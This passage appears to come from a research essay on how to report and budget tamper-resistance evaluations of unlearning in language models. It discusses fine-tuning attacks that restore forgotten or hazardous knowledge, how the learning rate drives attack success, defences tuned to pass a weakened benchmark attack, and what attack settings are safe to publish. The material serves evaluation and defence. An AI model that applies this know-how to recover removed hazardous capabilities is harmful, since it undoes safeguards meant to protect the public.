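| Attack settings | One epoch, AdamW, learning rate 10⁻⁵; separate sweeps of 18 settings | Schedule and warm-up; batch size given only for the retain-set attack |
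| Code | Public code, GPU type, numerical precision | Library versions |
| Seeds | Seed 42 at every stage | A second seed |
| Runs | One | Any estimate of spread |
| Selection | The model after one epoch | – |
| Scoring | Extraction strength, always taking the most likely token | – |
| Outputs | Average scores | Replies and question-level scores |
| Utility | 0.601 after the attack | – |
| Reference model | Extraction strength 0.060 before and 0.070 after the attack | – |

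Extraction strength needs no human check. The final score of 0.701 is easy to interpret because comparison with the reference model shows that most of the rise is not new learning, and because the attack left the model's utility intact.

The most important missing detail is which checkpoint was attacked. The other RMU checkpoint, used in the sweeps, reached only 0.461 under the same attack. The setup table covers all the experiments but lists only "OpenUnlearning defaults" for the existing methods. A second team that followed it and got 0.461 couldn't tell whether it had made a mistake or attacked the other checkpoint. Because the sweeps used a different checkpoint, they also don't show whether 10⁻⁵ was a good learning rate for the main one.

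The missing spread across seeds matters less when comparing RMU with FRP, whose final score was 0.121, because seed variation would have to be very large to close that gap. It would matter much more for two methods scoring, say, 0.12 and 0.14. Publishing the replies would carry little risk, since the authors described in TOFU's data are fictional.

### What a thorough search costs

The most practical objection to such a record is the computing time needed to fill it in. The main *TamperBench* search runs 40 trials of each of eight tuned attacks on each of 21 models, for a total of 6,720 runs, and each run yields a single score. Chen and colleagues put their shortest attack at about half an hour for a 1-billion-parameter model and more than an hour for one with 14 billion. At half an hour per run, the search would keep one GPU busy for 140 days.

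Much smaller searches are still useful. If a tester draws N configurations at random, the chance that at least one falls in the best share q of the search space is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

Ten random configurations have an 89% chance of including at least one from the best fifth. That one may still be much weaker than the best, as Kuo and colleagues' random configurations were, so ten runs are better used on settings that worked in earlier studies.

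A small search supports a narrower claim. A paper can report that ten configurations within a given range recovered at most 15%, but those ten failures can't support the conclusion that the method resists relearning. As with repeated runs, a larger search is needed mainly for claims of robustness.

### Defences built to pass the test

Developers can optimise their defences against a standard test. *TamperBench* shows the problem by tuning two defences, Booster and a version of TAR, against a weakened attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, tuning Booster lowered the StrongREJECT score after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no version of either defence scored below 0.82 on any of the three models. If the weakened attack had been the official benchmark, Booster would have seemed much more robust than it was.

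This is a good argument against relying on one fixed attack, but not against a standard record, because two teams can report the same ten items while using different attacks. A fixed attack is still useful for comparing results over time, as long as testers also search for stronger settings and try attacks that the developers didn't use during training.

An attack designed for a particular defence is a sensible addition to ordinary attacks but can't replace them, as Yin and colleagues' specialised attack showed. Sondej and colleagues found the same when they attacked their own method, RepSelect. Their attack estimates the directions RepSelect works with and applies the same kind of transformation before each training step, but it was weaker than ordinary fine-tuning in every case.

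### What is safe to publish

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that research on relearning could help people restore hazardous knowledge. They use only public benchmarks and release no model with restored hazardous capabilities. A full record carries some risk because it gives an attacker the best settings for a specific downloadable model, which they would otherwise have to search for.

Publishing most of the record carries a small risk, though. Pre-attack scores, seeds, selection rules and judge error rates give an attacker little help. Ordinary fine-tuning settings can be found by trial and error in a few dozen attempts, so keeping them secret would not protect a model much.

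When the forgotten subject is dangerous, a tester can publish which questions the attacked model answered correctly and let only vetted researchers see its written answers. On a multiple-choice test such as WMDP, the chosen letters are enough to recalculate accuracy. If one setting is far more effective against a widely used hazardous model, the tester could withhold its exact value but still report the range, the number of trials and the resulting score. Others could not then rerun that attack independently, so the tester should disclose in the paper what was withheld.

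Testers can partly fill this gap by running the same attack code on a model that has unlearned harmless facts about invented authors, and publishing everything about that run. This would show that the code works, although the success rate might not carry over to hazardous knowledge.

### One success is enough, sometimes

Some security researchers would object that averages are the wrong measure, because an attacker needs only one success. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this for some work. Red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, can provide what they call an existence proof, an example showing that a failure is possible. Such a proof needs no success rate, and failed attempts wouldn't weaken it.

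Worst-case scores may not show that one model is safer than another, because nearly every model may have at least one successful attack. In *TamperBench*, the worst-case scores of the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters all lie between 0.86 and 0.90. These scores show that all of the models are vulnerable but hardly distinguish between them.

Reporting an average alongside the worst case can show how hard an attacker has to search. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B had a worst-case score of 0.85, and the base version had 0.89. Their averages under malicious attacks were further apart, at 0.76 and 0.84. An attack picked at random would tend to do less damage to the instruction-tuned version, though a determined attacker could do almost as much to either. The developers caution that the Llama 3 models show the opposite pattern, so this isn't a general benefit of instruction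 tuning.

Reporting both numbers, with the number of attempts behind the maximum, settles most of the dispute.

### Where a small budget should go

Much of what a paper should report requires no extra attack runs. A team with little compute can still identify the checkpoint, list every setting and software version, explain how it chose and scored the result, and save the outputs. These steps should come first, because another team can run more seeds later but can't reconstruct a checkpoint that nobody kept.

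The first extra runs should vary the learning rate, which alone moved RMU's extraction strength from 0.047 to 0.611 in Chen and colleagues' sweep. If the strongest result is at an end of the tested range, the search should continue past it.

A paper must also report the reference model if the benchmark supplies one, as TOFU does. No such model exists for hazardous knowledge, so the best substitute is to test on facts outside the attack data.

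After that, repeating the best setting with fresh attack seeds gives an estimate of the spread. It also corrects for some of the luck in choosing that setting, if the team reports the average of the new runs separately from the run that won the search. These results take little space to report, as Tang and Khanna show with a short table that lists the result for each of three seeds.

For a 1-billion-parameter model, a reasonable plan would be five learning rates, four new seeds at the best learning rate, and three attacks on the reference model. At half an hour each, these 12 runs take six hours. They would support a claim about one checkpoint, but a claim about the unlearning method needs several trained models. Lanyon and colleagues' results suggest that any further compute should go to additional trained models before more attacks on the same one.
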